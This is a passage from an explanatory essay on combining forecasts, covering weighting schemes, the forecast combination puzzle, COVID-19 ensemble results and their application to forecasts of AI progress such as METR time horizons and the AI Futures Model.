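| 0 | 69% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 164% | 0.78 | 1.49 |

If the errors are independent, the best combination of the two forecasts has an error variance 31% below that of the first forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is only 4%. At 0.67, which is the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger, the second forecast adds nothing. An equally weighted average is better than the first forecast alone only if the correlation is below 0.25.

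The gain returns at higher correlations because the second forecast gets a negative weight. Both forecasts then usually miss on the same side, and the second misses by more, so the first forecast probably lies between the truth and the second. If the forecasts are 10 and 12, the best combination at a correlation of 0.9 is 8.7. This works only if the forecaster knows the correlation. If it is 0.5, the weights chosen for 0.9 produce an error variance of 2.03, about twice that of the first forecast alone.

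*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces Bates and Granger's original example, which used two methods to forecast the miles flown by airline passengers each month in 1953. The methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and the equal-weight average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150. The two methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.56, and if they had been uncorrelated, the average would have had a mean squared error of 96. The best weights were 53% and 47%, calculated with hindsight from all twelve months, and improved on equal weights by less than 0.1%.

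### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A forecaster has to estimate the variances and correlation from past errors. Combinations with estimated weights are often less accurate than simple averages, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle.

In 2009, Smith and Wallis explained much of the puzzle by errors in the estimated weights. For any weight w, the variance of the combined error equals

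V* + (w − w*)²D

where V* is the smallest possible variance and D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. Equal weights miss w* by a fixed amount, while estimated weights miss it by a random amount. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, it beats equal weights only when its standard error is smaller than the distance between w* and ½.

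With normally distributed errors and n past errors from each forecast, estimating the weight adds V*/(n − 2) to the combined forecast's variance. In the example above with a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights beat equal weights once the forecaster has 7 past errors from each forecast. If the second forecast's standard deviation were 1.2 doublings instead of 1.5, the best weights would be closer to equal and the forecaster would need 25. The errors must be independent and come from one regime. Forecasts of AI progress have far fewer such errors to draw on, since Epoch's backtest of the ECI contained only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods.

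In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues extend the argument to any number of forecasts. They add that forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts. The weights and forecasts are then correlated, which can bias the combination even if every forecast is unbiased.

Claeskens and colleagues also simulated the problem a million times for each of several processes, using 30 past observations to estimate the weights. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the full Bates-Granger weights raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with a simple average. When one forecast was much better, estimating the weights lowered the error variance by up to about 15%.

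Smith and Wallis recommended ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast only by the inverse of its mean squared error. These weights are always between 0 and 1 and require fewer estimates. In the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, they did at most about 1% worse when the forecasts were equally accurate and achieved most of the gain when one was much better.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) combined the predictions of 13 or 14 professional forecasters for American inflation, growth and unemployment between 1968 and 1990. Regression weights, which account for correlations between the forecasts, produced mean squared errors 64% to 117% larger than the simple average did. Weights that ignored correlations did as well as the simple average or up to 5% better. The puzzle is thus mainly a warning against estimating many correlations from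 little data, and much weaker evidence against giving a consistently better forecast somewhat more weight.

The simple average also owes part of its reputation to how researchers select forecasts. If they remove the poor ones first, the rest should get similar weights anyway. In one simulation by Qian and colleagues, a method called AFTER, which is designed to match the best single forecast, beat the simple average by about 5% when they kept 80% of the candidate models. When they kept only the best 10%, the two methods performed almost equally well. Qian and colleagues also suspect that researchers are more likely to report the simple average when it does well.

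### Weights after a break

Breaks provide a second explanation of the puzzle. Weights estimated before a break favour whichever forecast suited the earlier trend. Suppose one forecast assumes a fixed one doubling a year, while another tracks recent growth and is noisier. Before a break, the first might get a weight of 90%. If growth then rises to two doublings a year and the second forecast adapts, the weighted combination predicts 1.1 doublings and the equal-weight average predicts 1.5. Hendry and Clements showed in 2004 that when every model is wrong in some way and the variables behind the forecasts shift, methods that try to find the best weights may do worse than a simple average.

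Qian and colleagues found that this disadvantage depends on how much history the forecaster uses. They simulated series of 150 periods with breaks after periods 50 and 100, and combined six models that predict each value using one to six previous values. The table shows each method's error over the last 100 periods, relative to that of the simple average.

| Data used to estimate weights | Regression weights | Inverse-error weights | AFTER |
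|---|---|---|---|
| All past data | +2.6% | +0.5% | +4.7% |
| Latest 40 periods | +6.0% | −0.8% | −0.9% |
| Latest 20 periods | +64% | −2.0% | −4.8% |

The simple average beat every other method when the weights were estimated from all past data. When only the latest 20 periods were used, the two methods that avoid estimating correlations beat the average, while the regression did far worse. A shorter window removes outdated errors but leaves fewer errors for estimating the weights, the same trade-off as in estimating a growth rate.

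The gains are small, and they come from simulated regimes that lasted 50 periods, long enough to fill a 20-period window with new data. People forecasting AI rarely have 20 comparable past errors, let alone 20 since the latest break. The simulation is better evidence for the general idea behind adaptive weights, that older performance should count for less, than for any particular way of setting them.

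### Correcting the combined forecast

The errors of an average often have the same sign several times in a row. In Bates and Granger's airline example, the correlation between one month's error and the next was about 54%. Liu and Vasnev therefore add half of the latest error to the next combined forecast:

corrected forecast = average forecast + 0.5 × latest error of the average

This is a half-strength intercept correction, applied to the combined forecast instead of a single model's. In the airline example, it reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than the original averaging had made.

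Liu and Vasnev then tested the correction on the American survey of professional forecasters from 1969 to 2025. Outside the pandemic years, it reduced the RMSE of forecasts one quarter ahead by about 15% for unemployment, economic growth and industrial production, but not for inflation. With the pandemic included, it made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse, because it carried each extreme error into the next quarter.

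These gains also assume that the forecaster knows the previous quarter's error, but the official figure for that quarter usually comes out after the survey. When Liu and Vasnev used the latest error available at the time, adding half of it made forecasts of all four variables 6% to 15% worse outside the pandemic. Smaller corrections hardly helped. The benefit mostly disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. Someone who forecasts AI progress a year ahead must wait a year to learn the first comparable error, so the correction is of little use there.

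A break can make the correction harmful even with timely data. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts over 120 periods. At first the errors were persistent, with a correlation between one period and the next of 0.8 for one forecast and 0.6 for the other. Halfway through, these correlations fell to 0.2 and 0.1. After the break, adding half of the latest error raised the mean squared error by 11%. Estimating the best fraction from all past errors raised it by 21%, because that fraction still reflected the errors from before the break. When the errors instead became more persistent, the two corrections reduced the mean squared error by 45% and 38%.

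The breaks in this simulation change how persistent forecast errors are, not the trend itself. If growth speeds up and no forecaster adapts, all the forecasts err in the same direction, which resembles the favourable case. The harmful case is more like the moment when forecasters have caught up with the new trend but the correction still raises their average.

### Evidence from forecasting competitions

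*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the results of the M-competitions, which test combinations on many time series at once. In the first contest, which used 1,001 series, the simple average beat the individual models. In the fourth, M4, an equal-weight combination ranked third on yearly series, and the median of four simple models ranked sixth for point forecasts.

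Of the series in the M4 forecasting competition, the yearly ones are closest to AI data, because they tend to be short and have no seasonal pattern. The M4 results show that averaging a few sensible models sacrifices little accuracy, even compared with complicated methods, though some entries did better. But a ranking over many series is weak evidence of how well a method will forecast one series just after a break.

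Choosing which forecasts to combine matters as much as choosing their weights. Averaging works best if some forecasts are too high and others too low, but Wang and colleagues note that this is rare, because forecasters use similar methods and overlapping data. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, tested eight ensembles of up to ten models on retail sales and found that combining two or three models was often enough to achieve nearly the best accuracy.

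### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Forecasters can combine predictive distributions in two main ways, and the results can differ greatly. The first is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. If one distribution gives an outcome a 10% probability and the other gives it 30%, the combination gives it 20%.

The second method is to average the quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. The forecaster averages the two medians, then the two 95% quantiles, and so on for every level.

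Two of the year-ahead forecasts made from METR's January 2026 data are 19 hours and 93 hours. The table compares the two combinations of these forecasts, assuming each forecast is the centre of a normal distribution on the log scale with a standard deviation of half a doubling. This is roughly the measurement error in the horizon from which both forecasts start.

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles (log scale) |
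|---|---|---|
| Median | 42 hours | 42 hours |
| 90% interval | 12 to 145 hours | 24 to 74 hours |
| Probability of 30 to 60 hours | 10% | 68% |
| Number of peaks | 2 | 1 |

The variance of the linear pool is the average variance of the two distributions plus the variance of their centres, so disagreement between the centres widens the pool. In this case, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.25 doublings. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the pool has two peaks whenever their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The quantile average of two normal distributions is also normal, with the average centre and the average standard deviation, so disagreement between the centres does not widen it.

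Averaging probabilities makes sense if the forecasts rest on competing explanations, at most one of which is right. For example, if growth has either returned to its old rate or kept its new one, a horizon of around 42 hours is unlikely either way, and the averaged forecast also gives it a low probability. Averaging quantiles makes more sense if both forecasts are noisy estimates of the same growth rate, because the true value then probably lies between them.

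The better choice also depends on how wide the original distributions are. If each has the right width, pooling usually makes the combination too wide. If each is too narrow, as when a model doesn't account for possible breaks, the extra width is useful. Zanotti used quantile averages for the retail data and describes them as simple and often effective. But those data include thousands of series with long histories, so models can learn realistic widths from past errors. With AI data, pooling is the safer choice when the forecasts disagree about the regime.

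### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

A pool also needs weights. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. With equal prior probabilities, this weight is roughly proportional to

exp(−BIC / 2)

Applying this method to the five models of Epoch's record scores compared earlier gives 77% of the weight to the model with a pause after GPT-4, 9% to a jump with a new slope, 7% to a jump with the old slope, 6% to Epoch's bend and 1% to the single line. The combined growth rate is 15.2 points a year, up from 12.9 with equal weights. The 77% would be the probability that the pause model is true only if one of the five models were true and the scores from before 2023 were as precise as the later ones, but the earlier scores are less precise.

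Bayesian model averaging can assign a very high probability to a wrong model when none of the candidates is true. Suppose yearly growth is 3 doublings on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One model assumes an average of 2 and the other an average of 4, so both are equally wrong. After nine yearly observations, there is a 62% chance that noise alone will make the data more than 20 times as likely under one model as under the other. This chance rises with more data.

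Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on data the models had not seen, and it doesn't require any of the models to be true. When the forecasts are probability distributions, the forecaster usually picks the weights that maximise the sum of the log of the combined density at each actual outcome. In the example, the weights settle near 50% each, because a combination centred on 3 predicts better than either model alone.

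Qian and colleagues similarly distinguish two aims. If one candidate is about as good as any forecast can be, the forecaster should try to match it, and Bayesian model averaging suits this aim. If each candidate uses only part of the available information, a combination can beat them all, but finding the best weights takes more data. Because a forecaster often can't tell which situation applies, Qian and colleagues ran AFTER on three combined forecasts, including the simple average. On the professional forecasts, the result ranged from 10% better than the simple average to 3% worse.

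Neither Bayesian model averaging nor stacking solves the weighting problem for a short AI series. Bayesian model averaging can't directly weight METR's three growth rates because they were fitted to different stretches of data, so their BIC values are not comparable. Stacking could compare the rates' past forecasts, but there are too few of them. Any forecasts from before 2024 would also favour the long-run rate, because it fitted the data in that period. Equal weights, or weights openly chosen by judgement, are more defensible than weights estimated from three or four past errors.

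### Combining 19, 37 and 93 hours

Extending METR's three growth rates for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon gave 19, 37 and 93 hours. Their arithmetic mean is about 50 hours, their geometric mean about 40 and their median 37.

The arithmetic mean treats the three forecasts as equally likely scenarios and gives the expected horizon in hours. It also minimises the expected squared error in hours, so a miss of 20 hours counts the same whether the outcome is 30 hours or 300. The highest forecast accounts for 62% of the total after one year and about 83% after two, when the three forecasts are about 70, 255 and 1,610 hours and their mean is about 650. The mean grows 9-fold in the first year and 13-fold in the second, so a forecaster who reports arithmetic means is predicting accelerating growth, even though each of the three models assumes a constant growth rate.

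The geometric mean averages the forecasts in doublings, so being too high by a factor of 2 counts as much as being too low by the same factor. Since all three forecasts start from the same horizon, this equals averaging their growth rates. The averaging introduces no acceleration, and the combined forecast doubles every 125 days, reaching about 310 hours after two years.

The median ignores how far away the other forecasts are. With three forecasts, it is the one from the fit to data since 2023. Using the median helps when the set includes a poor forecast. Adding the 1,400 hours from akimakimov's six-month fit would raise the arithmetic mean from 50 to 387 hours and the geometric mean from 40 to 98, but the median only from 37 to 65. Wang and colleagues find little agreement among researchers on whether the mean or the median is generally more accurate, though several studies favour leaving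 out or limiting the most extreme forecasts when forecasts differ widely.

The geometric mean is the most reasonable of the three for a single number a year ahead, because the fits disagree about growth rates. For GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the three combinations gave 24 to 29 hours, all below the unconfirmed figure of roughly 40 hours.

The three fits are not independent, because they all use the models released since 2024 and start from the same measurement of Claude Opus 4.5. No method of averaging them can remove an error in that measurement. All three also assume that growth stays exponential and that METR's tasks represent difficulty correctly.

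Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, note that professional forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey use the same public information and tend to overestimate or underestimate growth together. Lee and Seregina therefore divide each forecaster's error into a common part and a part specific to that forecaster.

If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as

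n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, three forecasts are worth 1.15 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. Fitting more windows to METR's data therefore adds almost no information, and the range from 19 to 93 hours is not a probability interval. A forecast from other evidence, such as the growth of computing power, could add more than another fit to the same chart, provided its errors have different causes.

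## Changing the weights when conditions change

A forecaster can update the models' weights after every outcome instead of choosing them once. A simple rule cuts each model's weight according to its latest error, so the most accurate models gain influence. But after a long period of stable conditions, a model suited to different conditions has almost no weight left. If a break then makes it the best model, its weight takes a long time to recover. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addresses this problem with an algorithm called fixed share, which returns a little weight to the weakest models in every round.

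### How fixed share works

The forecaster starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Combine the models' forecasts using the current weights.
2. After the outcome, multiply each weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the model's loss, a measure of its error, and η sets how strongly the weights react.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
4. Take a fixed share α of each model's weight and divide it equally among the other models.

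Suppose a slow, a medium and a fast model always predict growth of one, two and three doublings per period. The loss is the squared error, η is ½ and α is 10%. An error of one doubling then multiplies a model's weight by 0.61, and an error of two doublings by 0.14. True growth is one doubling per period for eight periods, then a break raises it to three.

Just before the break, the slow, medium and fast models have weights of 81.7%, 12.6% and 5.7%. The first outcome after the break changes these to 11.1, 7.6 and 5.7, which rescale to 45%, 31% and 23%. The fast model then loses a tenth of its weight and gains half of what the other two lose, which brings it to 25%. The table compares the next rounds with those of a forecaster who skips the fourth step.

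| Outcomes since the break | Fast model's weight, no sharing | Combined forecast, no sharing | Fast model's weight, sharing | Combined forecast, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% | 1.0 | 6% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.1 | 25% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 1.3 | 47% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.002% | 1.6 | 61% | 2.5 |

Without sharing, the fast model's weight takes eight periods to catch up with the slow model's, which is as long as the old regime lasted. Sharing prevents this by keeping every model's weight at 5% or more. It also makes the forecast less accurate while conditions are stable, 1.2 instead of 1.0 at the end of the old regime. Over all eleven periods, the squared errors add up to 6.9 with sharing, 12.0 without it and 11.0 for an equal-weight average. The example has no noise, and the advantage of sharing would be smaller with real data.

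Herbster and Warmuth compared the algorithm with the best sequence of models that a forecaster could have picked with hindsight. If that sequence switches models k times in T rounds, fixed share's extra loss is at most of the order of

k log n + k log(T/k)

where n is the number of models. The guarantee is only relative to the available models. If they all miss a break, the best sequence misses it too.

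The share α is a guess about how often the best model changes, here once in ten periods. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune α automatically, losing as much accuracy as one would by having to learn how often a biased coin lands heads. With one or two known breaks in AI progress, the data would provide little information about α, so the forecaster's initial guess would matter most.

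Dynamic model averaging, which Adrian Raftery and colleagues introduced in 2010, is a Bayesian relative of fixed share. Before each new outcome, it raises every model's probability to a power slightly below 1, such as 0.99, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This moves the probabilities closer together and gives old errors less influence. But it sets no minimum weight, so a model that performs badly for long enough can lose nearly all its weight.

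### The Covid-19 forecasts and their score

The Covid-19 pandemic tested ensembles in real time and on a large scale, on short series with abrupt changes. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals and combined them into an ensemble for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In July 2020 the Hub switched from an equally weighted average of the forecasts to their median at each quantile, because a few teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong numbers.

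Researchers judged the forecasts by the weighted interval score (WIS), which rewards intervals that are narrow but still contain the outcome. A single interval from l to u scores

interval score = (u − l) + (2/q) × miss

Here q is the probability that the forecast leaves outside the interval, such as 0.5 for a 50% interval. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome lies inside. The full score combines K intervals with the error of the median m, where y is the outcome:

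WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (q/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Suppose a team predicts a median of 50 deaths, a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and a 90% interval of 25 to 75, and 30 people die. The 50% interval scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60, and the 90% interval scores its width, 50. The WIS is (10 + 15 + 2.5)/2.5, or 11 deaths. Lower scores are better. A team that predicted exactly 50 with no uncertainty would have scored 20.

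Relative WIS divides a model's score by that of a simple baseline and adjusts for which forecasts the model made. The Hub's baseline predicted that the latest week's number would continue, with a range based on past weekly changes.

### Deaths: a steadier forecast that still missed the turns

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline, on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021.

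The ensemble had the best relative WIS, 0.61. The best individual model, UMass-MechBayes, scored 0.63, but nobody knew in advance that it would do so well. Of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline, nine failed to beat the baseline, and the worst had a relative WIS of 3.17. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while those of three models contained only about a third.

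The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

The ensemble did much worse during rapid changes. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the models share, so the ensemble repeated these errors. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In its worst week for forecasts four weeks ahead, in early December 2020, 15 of 26 models did better than the ensemble.

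Cramer and colleagues warn against choosing models by their performance at turning points alone, because that would favour a model that always predicts dramatic change. Turning points are rare, so such a model would raise many false alarms between them.

*Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023) used formal tests to compare several teams' death forecasts with a simple time-series benchmark. No team beat the benchmark one week ahead, but some did three and four weeks ahead. Complicated models therefore helped most when the forecast was too far ahead for the latest death count to be a good guide.

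### Cases: failure at the turning points

Forecasts of reported cases were less reliable. Forecasters could use a rise in cases as an early signal of a rise in deaths, but they had no comparably clear signal for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts for the country, its states and its counties from July 2020 to December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline.

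Coverage was worst while cases were rising, when the forecasts could have been most useful. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Teams predicted increases most often at the peaks, just as growth was ending. In December 2021, during the Omicron wave, case counts in most locations fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval, even for forecasts made one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month.

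The baseline never predicted a change in trend, yet it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. The ensemble beat the baseline overall but was also overconfident, because combining quantiles gave it intervals about as wide as a typical model's.

One model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the ensemble on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team set by hand each week. Its success may support adaptive weights, but the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, and Lopez and colleagues could not determine why the model had done so well.

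### Did learning the weights help?

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the Hub could improve on equal weights. Their main method took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and made each one's weight proportional to

e^(−θ × relative WIS)

This resembles the second step of fixed share, but it uses a rolling window instead of sharing. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the best recent score. If θ is zero, all ten models get equal weight.

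From July 2020 to April 2021, while the researchers were developing the methods, learned weights improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Learned weights still improved the death forecasts, but they made the case forecasts much worse over the next two waves, with an average WIS about 2,000 to 2,400 cases higher than that of the equal-weight median.

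The weights failed because they changed too late. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and its weight rose as its record improved. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it was the worst model. Something similar happened to another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022. The weights that would have been best in one week were only weakly related to those that would have been best in the next, so past performance was little help in choosing them. For deaths, a few models were consistently good, and they received higher learned weights.

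Limiting any one model to 20–30% of the weight greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly around the peaks. The Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022, though the researchers had chosen it after seeing the failures. In a separate test on European data, learned weights did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. Many European models covered only a few countries, so often only a few of the ten selected models could be combined.

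The findings also depended on when researchers did the analysis. *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2021), an update by the Hub team, found modest but consistent gains for deaths, which the team's initial report had not found. The results for cases were unclear.

More recently, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of learning weights for flu forecasts over three American seasons, with each model's weight capped at 30%. The table shows the methods' WIS for national forecasts of hospital admissions, relative to the equal-weight median, so values below 1 are improvements.

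| Method and training period | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one method beat equal weights, but no single method did so in all three. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equal-weight median may remain the better choice until one method proves consistent.

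Their results for individual states are more encouraging. Both methods with a two-week training period beat equal weights in every season, by 2% to 13%. One likely reason is that the states together supply dozens of outcomes a week, while the national series supplies one. Flu spreads across state lines, so the state outcomes are not independent, but they still give more information than the national series alone about which models are currently doing well.

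Another approach is to train on earlier phases that resemble the current one instead of on recent weeks. *Enhancing COVID-19 ensemble forecasting model performance* (2022) describes a model that does this by estimating the current phase of the epidemic. It ranked second in two periods of rapid growth when most of the Hub's models did badly. Epidemics come in waves, so similar phases recur, but AI progress has had too few phases for a forecaster to learn which models do best in each kind.

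### How many AI forecasts are enough?

AI forecasters have far less data to learn from than the Hub did. Only a few comparable forecasts might resolve each year on a series such as METR's time horizon or the ECI. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter also cover overlapping periods, so four of them contain little more information than one or two independent forecasts.

For two unbiased forecasts, equal weights are best exactly when both have the same error variance, whatever the correlation between their errors. To tell whether the best weights differ from equal ones, a forecaster can therefore test whether the variances differ. A standard test correlates the sum of the two errors with their difference, since this correlation is zero if the variances are equal. Otherwise it is

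r = (σ₂² − σ₁²) / √[(σ₁² + σ₂²)² − 4ρ²σ₁²σ₂²]

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors and ρ is their correlation. The number of resolved forecasts that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is about

3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

The table gives this number for several cases.

| Worse forecast's typical error, relative to the better one's | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
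|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 240 | 181 | 90 |
| 1.5 times | 51 | 40 | 22 |
| 2 times | 20 | 16 | 11 |

If four independent forecasts resolve each year, it takes ten years to collect 40. Only about ten would have resolved in the regime that seems to have begun in 2024. With so few, it would be hard to tell which of two forecasters is less accurate, even if one's errors were twice as large as the other's. Errors that the two share make the comparison easier because they cancel out, but they also reduce how much combining the forecasts can improve accuracy.

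Learned weights can start to help before there are enough data to detect the improvement. In the case with errors 1.5 times as large and a correlation of 0.5, they beat equal weights on average after 7 past errors, but detecting the difference takes about 40. Estimation also adds less error when the aim is to match the best single forecast than when it is to find the best combination. Qian and colleagues cite a result by Yuhong Yang that the added error is of the order of log(K)/T for the first aim, with K forecasts and T outcomes, and about K log(1 + T/K)/T for the second when T is larger than K². With three forecasts and 12 outcomes, the second expression is more than four times the first, although neither includes the constants needed for an exact comparison.

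Large differences between growth rates show up much sooner. Over six months, forecasts based on METR's long-run and post-2024 doubling times differ by 1.13 doublings. If outcomes scatter around the correct forecast with a standard deviation of one doubling, each outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the correct growth rate by about 1.9 on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about five separate six-month forecasts, or two and a half years. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, it takes about two forecasts, or one year. Adaptive weights are therefore more useful for abandoning a growth rate that no longer holds than for ranking forecasters of similar skill.

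Data revisions can change even these comparisons. Ray and colleagues found that using revised rather than original figures could dramatically change models' relative performance. A revision like METR's change of task set, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, could easily change which of two forecasts was closer. A forecaster who updates weights should therefore decide in advance which version of the data to use to score each forecast.

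With so few outcomes, it makes sense to start from equal weights and move away from them slowly. Frutos and colleagues also suggest investigating this approach. A limit on each model's weight would help too, but the Hub's 30% limit cannot work with three models, because their weights would total at most 90%.

The choice of models matters more than the updating rule. The Hub's models used varied data and methods and still missed the same changes in trend. Many AI forecasts are less varied, since they fit different curves to the same chart. Without the fast model in the earlier example, no set of weights could raise the combined forecast above two doublings, when the truth was three. An AI ensemble should therefore include models that assume a slowdown or a further acceleration, even if they have done poorly so far. With a small weight, such a model has little effect on the combined forecast.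 If the other models predict three doublings and a slowdown model with a 5% weight predicts one, the combined forecast falls by only 0.1 doublings.

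## Forecasting from models of causes

The methods so far extrapolate a measured output, such as the time horizon, without representing why it grows. A causal model calculates the output from the inputs to AI research, mainly computing power, human labour and help from AI. If a forecaster expects an input to change, the model predicts how growth will change as a result, before that change appears in the data.

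Suppose the ECI is rising by 15 points a year, of which 5 come from more computing power for training and 10 from better software. Then

growth = 5c + 10s

where c is the growth of training compute and s is the pace of software research, both relative to today. If a chip shortage halves c, growth falls to 12.5 points a year. If AI assistance doubles s, growth rises to 25. A line through past scores predicts 15 in both cases.

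ECI scores alone don't show how the 15 points divide between compute and software, or how much AI assistance raises s, so the forecaster needs other evidence for both and often has to guess.

A model of causes can take in new data without changes to its equations. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and reached a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model added the effect of AI on AI research and gave a median of 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and that entering the new figures moves Davidson's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

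### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed current model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Model followed in December 2025. It simulates AI research as a loop:

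1. Training compute, the computing power for experiments, and human staff grow along assumed paths.
2. AI does a growing share of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster.
3. AI also acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, so each experiment produces more progress.
4. Software becomes more efficient, but each further gain takes more research than the last.
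5. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is and how much of the work it can do.

The ECI enters through the last step. The model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers obsolete. The third is the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work.

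The computer runs the loop many times with different parameter values, drawn from distributions that each forecaster chooses. The resulting dates form a predictive distribution. The group acknowledges that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its members then adjust the output for anything they think the model leaves out. In August 2026, for example, Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

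### Three anchors for the automated coder

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. At first the group estimated this from METR's time horizon, by guessing what horizon an automated coder would have and extrapolating until AI reached it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

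In August 2026 they therefore added two other anchors. The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the useful part is the uplift minus 1. They assume that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, an automated coder needs U, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

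Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with each estimate.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift required | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
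| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift is the least important of the three. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Present uplift matters much more and is poorly known. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026.

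The doubling time is also based largely on staff surveys. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The uplift above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

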